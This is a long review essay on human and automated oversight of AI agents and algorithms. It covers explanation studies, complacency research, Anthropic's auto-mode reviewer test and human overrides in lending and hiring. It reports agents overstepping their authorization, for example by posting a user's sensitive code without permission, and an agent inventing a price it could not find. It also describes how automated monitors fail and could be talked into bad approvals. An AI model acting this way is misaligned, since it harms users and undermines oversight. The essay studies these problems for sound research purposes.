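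In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. They compare this to computing problems whose solutions are slow to find but quick to check. They listed 29 comparisons from earlier studies and judged that the explanation allowed verification in five. In all five, people and AI together did better than either alone. This happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three the AI's recommendation and confidence were enough to produce the improvement without an explanation. Fok and Weld sorted the studies after the results were known, so the list is more an illustration of their theory than a test of it.

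An explanation can often confirm an answer but not refute it. A path through a wall proves that the AI made a mistake, but not that its chosen exit is wrong. Fok and Weld also imagine asking which of a maze's three exits is nearest. A valid path to one of them would not help much, but the shortest paths to all three would. The phonograph buyer likewise needed the other shops' prices as well as proof that her agent had stayed under $450.

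They limit their rule to single decisions, so it is consistent with much of what Dowding and Taylor say. The film viewer who learned that her recommender relied on flames could have used this to predict trouble with a new catalogue, but not to tell whether tonight's film was any good. An explanation can also misdescribe how the system reached its answer and still let the user check whether the answer is right.

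### What an explanation does to the cost of checking

Vasconcelos and colleagues treat overreliance as a choice. People weigh the effort of checking against what they expect to gain from it. Checking one decision is worthwhile if

chance of an error × share of errors caught × loss avoided > cost of checking

If the owner of the invoice firm checks the payments herself, each check is worth 0.02 × 0.7 × $150 = $2.10 and takes two minutes, which costs $1.33 at $40 an hour. If a fluent explanation convinces her that only 1% of the invoices are wrong, when the true rate is 2%, a check seems to be worth only $1.05, so she stops checking. If the explanation also points to the matching purchase order, so that a check takes one minute and costs $0.67, she will keep checking even if she believes the lower rate.

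An explanation can be persuasive, changing how likely the user thinks an error is, checkable, making it easier to find out whether there is one, or both. The middle column of this table is an interpretation, since none of the experiments directly measured the effort of checking.

| Explanation | Likely effect on the cost of checking | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Pricing formula | Higher, because there is more to read | Fewer |
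| Highlighted words in a beer review | Little change, because the whole review still matters | Fewer |
| Argument for a logic answer | Little change | Fewer |
| Written directions through a large maze | Little change | No clear difference |
| Highlighted path through a large maze | Much lower | More |

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. People with AI help did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. Explanations had no significant effect on either comparison. This would be expected if users could not check most of the explanations, as Fok and Weld's list suggests.

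For someone who delegates, the most useful finding of that analysis is that combining people with AI beat either alone when the people were better at the task, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. In one of the experiments, an AI spotted fake hotel reviews 73% of the time, people 55%, and the two together 69%. With the same design and an equally accurate AI, people identified birds correctly 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI's help. The researchers guess that people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the AI.

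Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read 420 papers. The overall pattern was the same, but this time explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. Explanations may have improved, or they may lead people to follow an AI that is better than they are, which would raise scores without helping anyone catch an error. The researchers call this part of the analysis exploratory and say it does not establish causes.

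### Plans from AI agents

When an agent plans a task before carrying it out, the user can check the plan before any money is spent. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people and six simulated everyday tasks, such as booking a flight and paying by credit card. Some participants could change the agent's plan, step in while it acted, or both. Their involvement could fix bad plans and mistakes in execution, and so improve results. However, it did not make their trust match the agent's performance. It also took considerable mental effort, lowered their confidence in their decisions, and in some tasks made the plan worse.

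He and colleagues think that plausible plans misled people into trusting an agent that was wrong. This is a problem for Desai and Riedl's proposal that agents explain themselves before they act. In their example, the user could have objected to the $150 courier because the notice would have included a choice she could judge. A plan to "find a suitable courier, then book it" is just as reasonable but gives her nothing to object to.

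In a preliminary study, *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that explanations from a language model made people more accurate at judging whether its plans were correct, with little effect on their trust. The plans were written in a formal planning language, in which each action has stated conditions and effects. A reader can check each step against these rules, which may be why the explanations helped, whereas plausible plans for everyday tasks did not.

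### Logs and summaries

When an agent finishes a task, the usual evidence of its work is a log of everything it did. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) examined the logs of 96 web tasks and found that an agent took about 12 steps per task, of which only three were needed to check its answer. The rest were failed attempts, scrolling and abandoned searches.

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied how people cope with such logs. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. Participants used Magentic-UI, a research system in which an agent operates a web browser. In one task, the agent had to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and made one up. Only three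 participants noticed, and none of them reached the right answer.

The researchers next tried three shorter summaries of finished tasks, with the full log still available. Participants had to say whether the agent's answer was correct.

| Summary | Wrong answers judged properly | Right answers judged properly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
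| Short text with links to screenshots | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Checklist of requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

Each summary came with different tasks, so these figures are only suggestive. The participants' comments are more informative. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process seemed reasonable. Participants caught the smallest share of errors with the flowchart, which displayed that process most clearly. A reasonable process can still contain a wrong price, just as a reasonable argument can support a wrong answer to a logic question.

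The third study compared the ordinary log with a new display that linked a checklist of requirements and assumptions to the relevant parts of the log. Each participant judged four answers with the log and four with the new display, and half of the answers were wrong. The share of correct judgments rose from 73% with the log to 77% with the new display. However, the reported averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, and that the improvement came entirely from rejecting two fewer right answers with the new one.

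Participants who caught an error needed about 230 seconds with the new display instead of 271, although with so few people this difference could be chance. The display also made participants who missed an error more confident. They rated their confidence at 4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6 for the ordinary log. One likely reason is that the display put a green check mark next to each requirement that the agent had assessed as met, even when the assessment was wrong. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) addresses what an agent's summary contains in the first place, regardless of how carefully the user reads it.

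Zhang and colleagues gave users direct evidence instead. Their display reopens the web pages behind the agent's answer, with the same search terms and filters, and highlights the relevant parts. If the agent looked for apartments in the wrong town, the user sees the wrong town in the search box and can correct it there. Fourteen people each checked eight answers, half of them wrong, and had to submit the right answer each time. They used this display for four answers, and for the other four they saw the agent's answer with links to its sources. They could read the full log for all eight.

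| | Answer with source links | Reopened pages |
|---|---|---|
| Time to a correct answer | 168 seconds | 130 seconds |
| Correct when the agent was right | 89% | 96% |
| Correct when the agent was wrong | 61% | 68% |
| Confidence, out of 7 | 4.8 | 6.1 |

The evidence for the time saving is statistically strong, but the gain in accuracy could be due to chance. When the agent was wrong, the difference was two more correct answers out of 28. An experiment would need about 700 wrong answers from the agent for each display to detect a difference of that size reliably. The question is worth settling because raising the invoice clerk's catch rate by seven percentage points would save the firm about $43 a week.

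This evidence suggests that with better displays, each check takes less effort but users catch roughly the same share of errors. That lowers the agency cost as long as people keep checking. Some of Zhang and colleagues' participants only confirmed that the agent had taken the expected actions and then accepted its answer. If greater confidence makes users skip checks altogether, this reduction in agency cost could disappear.

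*From Watching to Steering* (2026) tested a visual display that shows programmers what a coding agent has done. Twenty people answered questions about ten recorded sessions. They understood the sessions and located errors better and faster with the display than with the agent's ordinary text log. The display would help someone who already suspects a fault, but it is less clear that it would alert someone who suspects nothing.

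### Stated reasoning and missing steps

Many models also explain their answers by writing out their reasoning. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people read chains of reasoning, some of which contained errors. Their trust in the model depended mostly on whether they agreed with its answer, even when the reasoning was flawed. People who trusted the model more noticed fewer errors. This is a correlation, and it may arise partly because noticing an error gives people a reason to trust the model less.

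Participants in that study were particularly bad at noticing omitted steps. People who examined long reasoning for *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) complained that it was repetitive and hard to follow, and they used web searches and their own knowledge to check it. A missing step is harder to catch than a wrong one because the reader has to think of it first. Similarly, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' participants could check the facts an agent reported, but not whether it had searched in all the right places.

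Showing users the evidence for an answer can expose some omissions. Zhang and colleagues describe an agent that was asked for the wheelchair-accessible bar nearest a museum in Philadelphia and answered from memory, without opening any page that supported its answer. Their display shows such an answer with no evidence, which is easier to notice than a gap in fluent reasoning.

### Users with their own money at stake

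Most of these participants had little to lose, and those in the apartment experiments lost nothing if they made a bad estimate. Vasconcelos and colleagues paid 114 people either 1 cent or 50 cents for each correct maze, and the larger bonus reduced overreliance. Users with their own money at risk may therefore check more carefully than most of these participants did.

Users may check less outside experiments than participants do in them. Zhang and colleagues' participants knew that a researcher was watching and that their job was to submit correct answers. People usually delegate a task because they don't want to spend time on it, and several of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' participants said they would not make as much effort in everyday life. The experiments also contained far more errors than most users would tolerate. In both comparisons of agent displays, half of the answers were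 wrong, while the invoice agent gets one payment in 50 wrong. People who expect half of the answers to be wrong read them differently than they would after approving 49 correct invoices.

A single session also gives people little chance to learn which mistakes an agent tends to make. Over several months, a user may discover that her agent is reliable with prices but often gets dates wrong, and check only the dates. The same explanation could become more useful as she learns where to look, or she might stop reading it.

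Laboratory tasks also need an answer key, which excludes many of the losses that matter to someone who delegates. In the aquarium task, the agent assumed that the family did not live in Washington State, where residents pay a different price. Only two participants noticed. Others disagreed about whether to use weekend prices or an average. A family can easily tell which assumptions fit its own case, but an outsider cannot. Participants in the last study thought that the list of assumptions would be more useful in daily life than in the experiment. An experiment that scores everyone against the same key would not measure this benefit.

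A firm can partly answer the question for itself with a method from these experiments. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026), researchers planted known errors in a model's reasoning, then recorded separately whether people found them and how far they would rely on the reasoning. The invoice firm could mix 20 wrong invoices, each with an explanation, into the clerk's normal work and block their payment. A clerk who catches 70% of errors should find about 14 of them, and one who catches 30% should find about six. If the firm counts ten or more as a good result, it will mistake one clerk for the other less than 5% of the time. The planted errors must resemble the agent's real ones, and their explanations must be as plausible as those the agent writes when it is wrong.

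## Experiments on whether users stay vigilant and intervene well

A clerk who checks an AI agent's invoice payments may find most of the planted errors in his first week, but fewer after six months of correct invoices. When he does find an error, he may respond badly, for instance by no longer using a good agent after one bad payment. Psychologists studied both problems in control rooms and cockpits long before people delegated work to language models.

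### Why people make poor monitors

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) wrote that designers automate whatever they can in industrial plants and leave the rest to the operators, who usually have to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. She argued that people are badly suited to both jobs.

Earlier experiments had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can replace the watcher, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Some plants made operators keep a log to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without taking them in. Even an attentive operator cannot check a computer's decisions as it makes them if engineers installed it because it decides faster and better than he does. He can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable,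 a job Bainbridge called "an impossible task".

Taking over is hard because skills fade without use and it takes time to learn what a plant is doing. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator responding to an alarm has had no such preparation, and he needs more skill than usual because something has already gone wrong. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it until nobody can correct it, so Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously.

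She proposed that operators run the plant by hand briefly each shift, or practise on a simulator. She concluded that the most reliable systems, which seldom need anyone to step in, may need the most spending on training. A user who buys a better agent may save money on errors but have to spend some of the savings on staying competent.

Bainbridge drew on other people's studies, but *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) tested the point about monitoring directly. Forty people flew a simulated aircraft in four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while software monitored the gauges and corrected most faults, and they had to catch the faults it missed. The software's reliability stayed constant for some people and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people whose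 software had constant reliability were substantially worse at catching missed faults than those whose software varied.

*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) gives more detail from a version with 24 people. Sixteen faults occurred every ten minutes. The software caught 14 of them when its reliability was high and nine when it was low. People whose software varied in reliability were soon catching more than 80% of its misses, while the detection rate stayed low among those whose software had constant reliability. They grew as complacent about constant software that missed seven faults in 16 as about constant software that missed two. When the researchers switched the software off for the last 20 minutes, the constant-reliability group improved but still did worse than the variable-reliability group.

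In the 1993 experiment, people who only had to watch the gauges caught the software's misses very efficiently, however reliable it was. Faults came every few minutes, far more often than the rare events Bainbridge had in mind, so the result doesn't contradict her. It is also little reassurance to someone who delegates in order to do other work. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review, found complacency in experts as well as novices and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it.

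### One dangerous command among the prompts

Many more people now face this problem because they use AI agents. Many agents show the user an approval prompt, a request for permission, before they run a command or change a file. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that on most plans its coding agent, Claude Code, would by default replace these prompts with review by a second AI system. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the experiment behind this decision.

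A research vendor hired 1,053 testers to work with the agent in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, since only the text had changed. The automated reviewer judged the same commands. Anthropic reports four counts, and the rest of this table is calculated from them.

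| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the reviewer stopped 89%. Testers who saw the command early in a session stopped it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. The reviewer's rate did not change with session length.

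The decline fits Bainbridge's argument, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different people. Those who got through more than 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start.

Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it benefits when customers let agents run for longer. The testers had no code of their own to lose, and people in the maze experiments checked more carefully when a larger bonus was at stake, so real users may do better than 13.6%. They may also do worse, because no evaluator is watching them and the commands that harm them are seldom so plainly dangerous. These limits make the exact figures doubtful, but they could not easily explain a gap of 75 percentage points.

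The reviewer's 89% is also uncertain. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes tests of an earlier version of the reviewer on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. The reviewer missed 17% of them, and with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. It also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. These mistakes usually do little harm, because the agent tries another way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software returns the decision to the user.

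The reviewer reads the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's reasons. Anthropic removed the reasons so that the agent could not talk the reviewer into a bad decision. In tests, the reviewer did worse when it received both the reasons and the results of the agent's actions. Persuasive explanations may therefore be a problem for automated monitors as well as for people.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

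### Attention after a visible failure

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied faults that nothing draws attention to, unlike a dangerous command, which is visible in the prompt. Thirty-six people used a coding agent for six short programming tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed a set of automatic checks in two, and passed the checks but broke one of the written requirements in the other two. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions.

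Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden faults (39%). In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence in the result at four or five out of five. Time spent was a better guide than confidence to whether they had fixed the fault, averaging 10.8 minutes when they had and 5.8 when they had not. Participants who fixed a fault also spent a larger share of their time not typing, probably because they were reading. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the faults and beginners 17%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

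In earlier interviews, people said that a visible failure made them start checking again. The experiment suggests that this effect wears off quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults when the previous task had failed its checks, but only one of 11 when a single correct task came between the failure and the fault. The second figure comes from six people, and the tasks varied a lot in difficulty. Dissanayake and colleagues still found a difference after adjusting for difficulty, but the test should be repeated on a larger scale before anyone relies on the result.

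Between the third and fourth tasks, participants learned how their first solutions had actually performed. They fixed 28% of the hidden faults before this feedback and 51% afterwards. Every participant received the feedback, so some of the gain may have come from practice. Most users never get such feedback, because unnoticed faults go unreported.

### Remedies for tired users

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) combines the old findings with the new ones. It describes approval fatigue, in which users who answer repeated prompts stop paying attention to what they approve. Over time, users who delegate a task also stop practising it and lose the skill they need to judge the agent's work, and beginners may never acquire that skill.

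The third step in Mitchell and colleagues' argument is a feedback loop. Training an agent on tired users' approvals, like training it on users' ratings of its plans, rewards work that looks good, such as confident summaries. Those summaries then make users even more careless. They describe this loop as potential, and no experiment has yet shown it happening.

They propose six groups of remedies but do not test them. Other experiments bear on parts of each.

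| Remedy | Example | Related evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate friction | The user records a view before seeing the agent's | Pricing formulas did no detectable harm when people first wrote down their own estimates |
| Fewer, better-chosen decisions | The agent asks only about actions that need judgment | Planning first went with fewer problematic actions |
| Monitoring the user | Planted errors, or a record of review times | People who fixed hidden faults took nearly twice as long |
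| Training | Regular work without AI | Better programmers fixed more faults, but practice does not cure complacency |
| Scheduling | Breaks and rotation | Testers stopped fewer commands late in a session |
| Changes to the role | Rewards for careful checking | A larger bonus reduced overreliance in the mazes |

*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four ways of supervising an agent on live websites, with 48 participants. The agent took fewer problematic actions under the strategies built around a plan, but these strategies did not improve users' success at correcting problematic actions as much once those actions were visible. Interviews suggested that people stepped in when they recognized that a risky moment needed their judgment, and that having the controls was not enough.

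Planted errors have a drawback that Mitchell and colleagues do not list. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting the computer. The invoice firm could avoid this by telling the clerk after each test which errors it had planted. This would also give him the feedback that most users lack. Mitchell and colleagues do warn that measuring how carefully people review is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the data to judge staff.

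They also argue that better tools and fuller explanations are only part of the solution, because users need skill and attention to benefit from an explanation, and both decline with heavy use of agents. They cite early evidence that people dislike the systems that reduce their overreliance, so a vendor who adds friction may lose customers.

### Users who overrule or give up too soon

Complacent users intervene too little, but *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) documented the opposite mistake. In some of the experiments, people forecast how well business students would do, based on the students' applications. Some first saw a statistical model's forecasts and how far off they were. Everyone then chose whether to stake a bonus on the model's forecasts or on a person's. People who had seen the model err were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it beat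 the person.

This reaction can be expensive. If the owner of the invoice firm returns to manual work after seeing one bad payment, her weekly cost rises from about $447 to $1,333, even if her staff never make a mistake.

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people chose an imperfect model considerably more often if they could adjust its forecasts, and that they forecast better as a result. People chose the model about as often when they could adjust the forecasts by only a few points as when the limit was looser, which suggests that they wanted some control but did not much care how much. A tight limit also restricts how much a bad adjustment can worsen a forecast.

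Cheng and Chouldechova (2023) repeated the test in a paper also called *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* and mostly confirmed the result. They also let people influence how the model was built. Choosing the type of algorithm made people more willing to use it, but choosing its inputs did not. Combining this control with the power to adjust forecasts brought no further gain.

*Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found, by contrast, that people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person. The preference weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. The participants had not watched the algorithm fail, which probably explains much of the difference from Dietvorst and colleagues' results.

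The same user can therefore approve too much while errors stay hidden, then give up an agent that is still better than the alternative when an error finally shows. Counting errors over many decisions protects against both mistakes. Letting users make small adjustments calls for more caution, since it worked so well in these experiments partly because the model was better than the people using it. A few harmless controls might also persuade someone to keep an agent she ought to replace, and a vendor would have a motive to offer them.

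### Agents that exceed their authority

Users cannot intervene if the agent acts without asking. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents do things their users never authorized. They started from 44 documented cases and built 286 tasks, each with an instruction, a test of whether the agent had finished, and a list of actions outside its authority. In one task the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. The agent finds the right fix but also uses the user's account to post a reply that includes sensitive code.

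They ran every task with four models at two levels of reasoning effort, on three software frameworks for running agents, for a total of 6,864 runs. Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for the best combination of model and framework to 26.6% for the worst. More reasoning made almost no difference (19.3% at low effort, 19.1% at high). In matched pairs of tasks, agents exceeded their authority more often under the ordinary pressures of work than when an attacker had planted instructions (23.5% against 17.6%).

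Users who judge an agent by its results would miss most cases where it exceeds its authority. Agents did so in 19.1% of the runs where they completed the task, almost the same as the overall rate. More than a third of all violations happened in tasks where overstepping did no direct harm to safety or privacy, so no damage would have alerted the user either.

Zhang and colleagues overstate their result when they write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to overstep in one. They built the tasks from known failures and put some source of pressure into each, so the rate in everyday work could be much lower. The true rate on the tested tasks could be higher than they measured, because they counted only the violations on their lists.

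Agents that consulted the user before finishing exceeded their authority in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for agents that did not. The difference held after adjusting for the model, framework and type of task, though more cautious agents may still both ask more and overstep less. The simulated user in these tests refused every proposal outside the agent's authority and never grew tired. Anthropic's testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands they were asked to review, so asking real people more often may do much less to keep agents within their authority.

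### A person, a second system or a fixed limit

To compare the possible monitors, suppose a programmer's agent produces 100 approval prompts a day, and each takes her six seconds. One prompt in 1,000 is for a command that would cost her $1,000. Her time is worth $40 an hour. The detection rates come from Anthropic's experiment, and the comparison omits the reviewer's small running cost.

| Monitor | Cost of her time per day | Residual loss per day | Total |
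|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | $100 | $100 |
| The programmer, on every prompt | $7 | $86 | $93 |
| Automated reviewer | $0 | $11 | $11 |
| Reviewer, then the programmer on every prompt | $7 | $10 | $17 |

Reading every prompt is barely worth the user's time, and if her detection rate drops to 5%, she would do better not to read them. Having her check alongside the automated reviewer makes things worse, because the testers caught only six of the 116 commands that it let through. Ten minutes of her time would be worthwhile only if she caught about 60% of what the reviewer misses, while one minute a day spent on the few actions that could do the most damage would be worthwhile if she caught 6%.

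So a second system is the better monitor for frequent, fast actions that someone can recognize as dangerous without knowing the user well. A person is better when the decision depends on what the user wants, as when the reviewer misread consent, as long as there are few such decisions and the person has time to think. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite several systems in which people working with a web agent achieved more than the agent alone. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

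Fixed limits work best when the user can state the boundary in advance. An account that can read a forum but not post would have prevented the leak of the sensitive code, even with a confused agent and a tired user. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites work anticipating attacks designed to wear users down with prompts, which wouldn't work against a fixed limit. But no permission setting can express "delete only the messages I wouldn't miss", and a limit strict enough to be safe would stop the agent from doing that job.

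Most users will need limits on what the agent must never do, a reviewer for most of its actions, and their own attention for the few that remain. Bainbridge's question of who notices when the alarm stops working then applies to the reviewer. A user who hands her approvals to a reviewer could check a random sample of its decisions each week, when she isn't in the middle of other work, and count the errors as the invoice firm does. But at the rates above, the reviewer lets through only about one dangerous command every 90 days, so a small sample would almost never contain one, and she would have to plant some dangerous commands to test whether the reviewer catches them.

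## What records of deployed systems show

When a person overrules an algorithm in ordinary work, nobody knows at the time which of them is right, unlike in tests of monitors where the firm planted the errors itself. Retailers, employers and lenders can often find out later, because they eventually see the profit or loss. Vendors of AI agents have far larger records, but these mostly show what users did and seldom how it turned out.

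### A retailer that ignored some of its buyers

Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power*, studied a car parts retailer whose software flagged underperforming products for removal from particular stores. The retailer's buyers rejected more than half of these recommendations and kept the products. To test whether the buyers were acting on knowledge or pride, the retailer followed their overrides in some stores and ignored them in others, choosing the stores at random. The 12-month test covered more than 30,000 products, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021).

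The stores that followed the overrides were 5.77% less profitable. For products new to the market, however, the overrides raised profit by more than 23%. The software had no sales history for these products, whereas the buyers talked to suppliers, who see early demand through car dealers. If new products brought in 3% of the profit, for example, following the overrides only for those products would raise total profit by about 0.7%. Most of the retailer's potential gain would come from no longer letting buyers overrule the software on older products.

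A later experiment had the opposite overall result. Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025) let merchants at a spare parts chain adjust the demand forecasts that went into a stocking algorithm, and profit was 4.92% higher than when the algorithm ran without their changes (*Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*).

The researchers also worked out when such adjustments help. Suppose the software forecasts sales of 100 and customers want 80, so its error ε is 20. A merchant who changes the forecast by η leaves an error of ε + η. The squared error falls only if the merchant lowers the forecast by less than 40, because a bigger cut overshoots by more than the software was wrong to begin with. Across many forecasts, if the adjustments average about zero, the condition becomes

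covariance of ε and η < −½ × variance of η

According to Kesavan and colleagues, the merchants' adjustments removed about 4,130 units of squared error and added about 2,360, so they reduced error overall. A merchant who knows something useful can still add more error than they remove by overreacting to it.

The fifth of products with the highest margins accounted for 97% of the net gain in profit from the merchants' adjustments, and adjustments to some low-margin products lowered profit. The adjustments cut the average squared error by 61% for new products but barely changed it for established ones. Yet the merchants changed the forecasts of about four in five established products, whether the margins were high or low. The chain could have saved much of their time with little loss of profit.

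The two experiments involved different decisions, so comparing them cannot show exactly why one kind of override worked better. One possible reason is that the buyers in the first could only keep what the software recommended dropping, so all their overrides went in the same direction, whereas the merchants in the second could raise or lower a forecast, and the software still calculated the stock.

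Unnecessary overrides may be a more common mistake than missed ones. FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance* reports that managers who could overrule a stocking model overrode it when they probably should not have in 38% of decisions, and failed to step in when they might have improved on it in about 10%.

### Managers who think they know better

A firm that cannot run such an experiment can still learn by comparing its managers. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that hired for simple service jobs, similar to data entry or call center work. An online test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, but managers could hire whomever they preferred. The test contained useful information, since new workers stayed about 25% longer once a location adopted it. Longer stays are valuable in these jobs because the median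 worker leaves after 99 days and spends the first several weeks in paid training.

The researchers counted an exception each time a manager hired someone ahead of a better-rated applicant, then divided the total by the largest number possible. If six greens and four yellows apply for two jobs and the manager hires one of each, the yellow is hired ahead of the five remaining greens, which makes five exceptions out of a possible 12.

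Managers may make exceptions because they know something about the applicant or because they are biased or mistaken. If they made exceptions only when they knew more, managers who made more of them should have ended up with better workers. Hoffman and colleagues studied 445 managers and found the opposite. Workers left 6% to 7% sooner under managers whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher. Applicants who were passed over and hired in a later month also stayed longer than those hired ahead of them. The difference was about 14% when the applicant passed over was rated green and the one hired first was rated red.

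The firms' records did not include job offers, so some apparent exceptions were probably cases in which green-rated applicants had declined an offer. The pattern persisted in applicant pools with at least as many green-rated applicants as jobs, where this explanation is less likely. In the smaller set of firms that measured output per hour, exceptions did not bring in more productive workers either. The managers generally did not supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes.

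A few people may override an algorithm well even when most do so badly. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2025) examined judges who set bail with an algorithm's advice. When they overrode it, 90% of them did worse than the algorithm, and most made choices no better than random. The other 10% were more accurate and fairer than the algorithm. They were more likely than the other judges to use relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and less likely to overreact to striking events.

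This suggests that a firm should decide person by person who may override. It needs about 70 overrides with known results from each person to have less than a 5% chance of confusing someone who is right 60% of the time with someone who is right 40% of the time. A large lender can collect that many in weeks, but the invoice firm's clerk, who finds about three errors a week, would need almost half a year.

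### What loan officers add and take away

*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses unusually detailed records of why people overrode an algorithm. A Chinese company that lends to small businesses let software make all its lending decisions from 2021, then brought loan officers back in mid-2023. The software now recommends whether to lend, how much, at what rate and for how long. A randomly assigned officer talks to the applicant online for about half an hour, makes the final decision and gives written reasons for it.

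The study covers 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. The loans earned an average of 13,153 yuan each, compared with an estimated 12,109 if the company had followed the software. The officers lowered the profit on about 43% of the loans.

The estimated gain is less certain than the results of the retail experiments, because the company never made the loans that the software recommended. The software had advised against 61% of the loans in the sample, and the researchers assumed that the company would have lent that money to somebody else at the average rate. They also assumed that loans of the sizes the software recommended would have defaulted as often as the loans the officers granted, which were larger on average. If smaller loans default less often, the software's advice was better than this estimate suggests.

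The differences between loans are more informative because the same assumptions apply throughout. On average, officers added 0.21 yuan of profit per 100 yuan lent. The table compares loans with and without each feature.

| Feature of the loan | Difference in what the officer added, per 100 yuan lent |
|---|---|
| The officer noted that family members would support the borrower | +0.46 |
| The officer noted an explanation for a lawsuit or odd cash flow | +0.44 |
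| The officer and borrower came from the same hometown | −1.00 |
| The officer was behind colleagues in the number of approvals | −0.70 |
| The borrower also had loans from other lenders | −1.47 |
| The officer asked for documents the software had already processed | −0.48 |
| The officer decided during the busiest hours | −0.23 |

The software used more than 20,000 variables, but apparently none captured what an officer could learn by asking whether a borrower's children would help repay the loan. Officers did worst on borrowers with several lenders, whose cases required a complicated calculation that the software did well. The company also showed every officer's progress in real time on a large screen, which probably encouraged the slower ones to approve loans they should have refused.

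In July 2024, the company began evaluating officers on default rates as well as approvals. After that, some of what officers learned in interviews added more to profit, and hometown ties did less damage. But loans to borrowers with several lenders and decisions made at busy times turned out worse than before. Incentive pay has little effect on software but does affect the people who oversee it, and here it seems to have made them both more careful and more inclined to distrust good advice.

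Other studies of lending mostly fit this account. In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) gave a random half of the lenders in their study a slider to adjust a machine's credit score. According to Chen and colleagues, this extra discretion lowered credit risk, especially for private clients without social media accounts, about whom the machine presumably knew less. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) reports an experiment in which loan officers made fairer and more accurate decisions when encouraged to question an AI's recommendations. In car lending, by contrast, *Rise of the Machines* found that an algorithm earned 10.2% more profit than human underwriters, and that the gap was larger where the underwriters' interests were likely to conflict with the lender's.

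Overriding therefore tends to lower the residual loss when the person has relevant information that the algorithm lacks and wants the same thing as the principal. For example, a clerk might stop a payment because the supplier has phoned to say its bank details were stolen. Overriding tends to add to the loss when the person only reinterprets data that the algorithm has already used, as a clerk may well be doing when he stops a payment because the amount looks odd. If the invoice firm asked its clerk to note a reason for each override, it could see after some months which reasons had saved money.

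### More freedom and more interruptions

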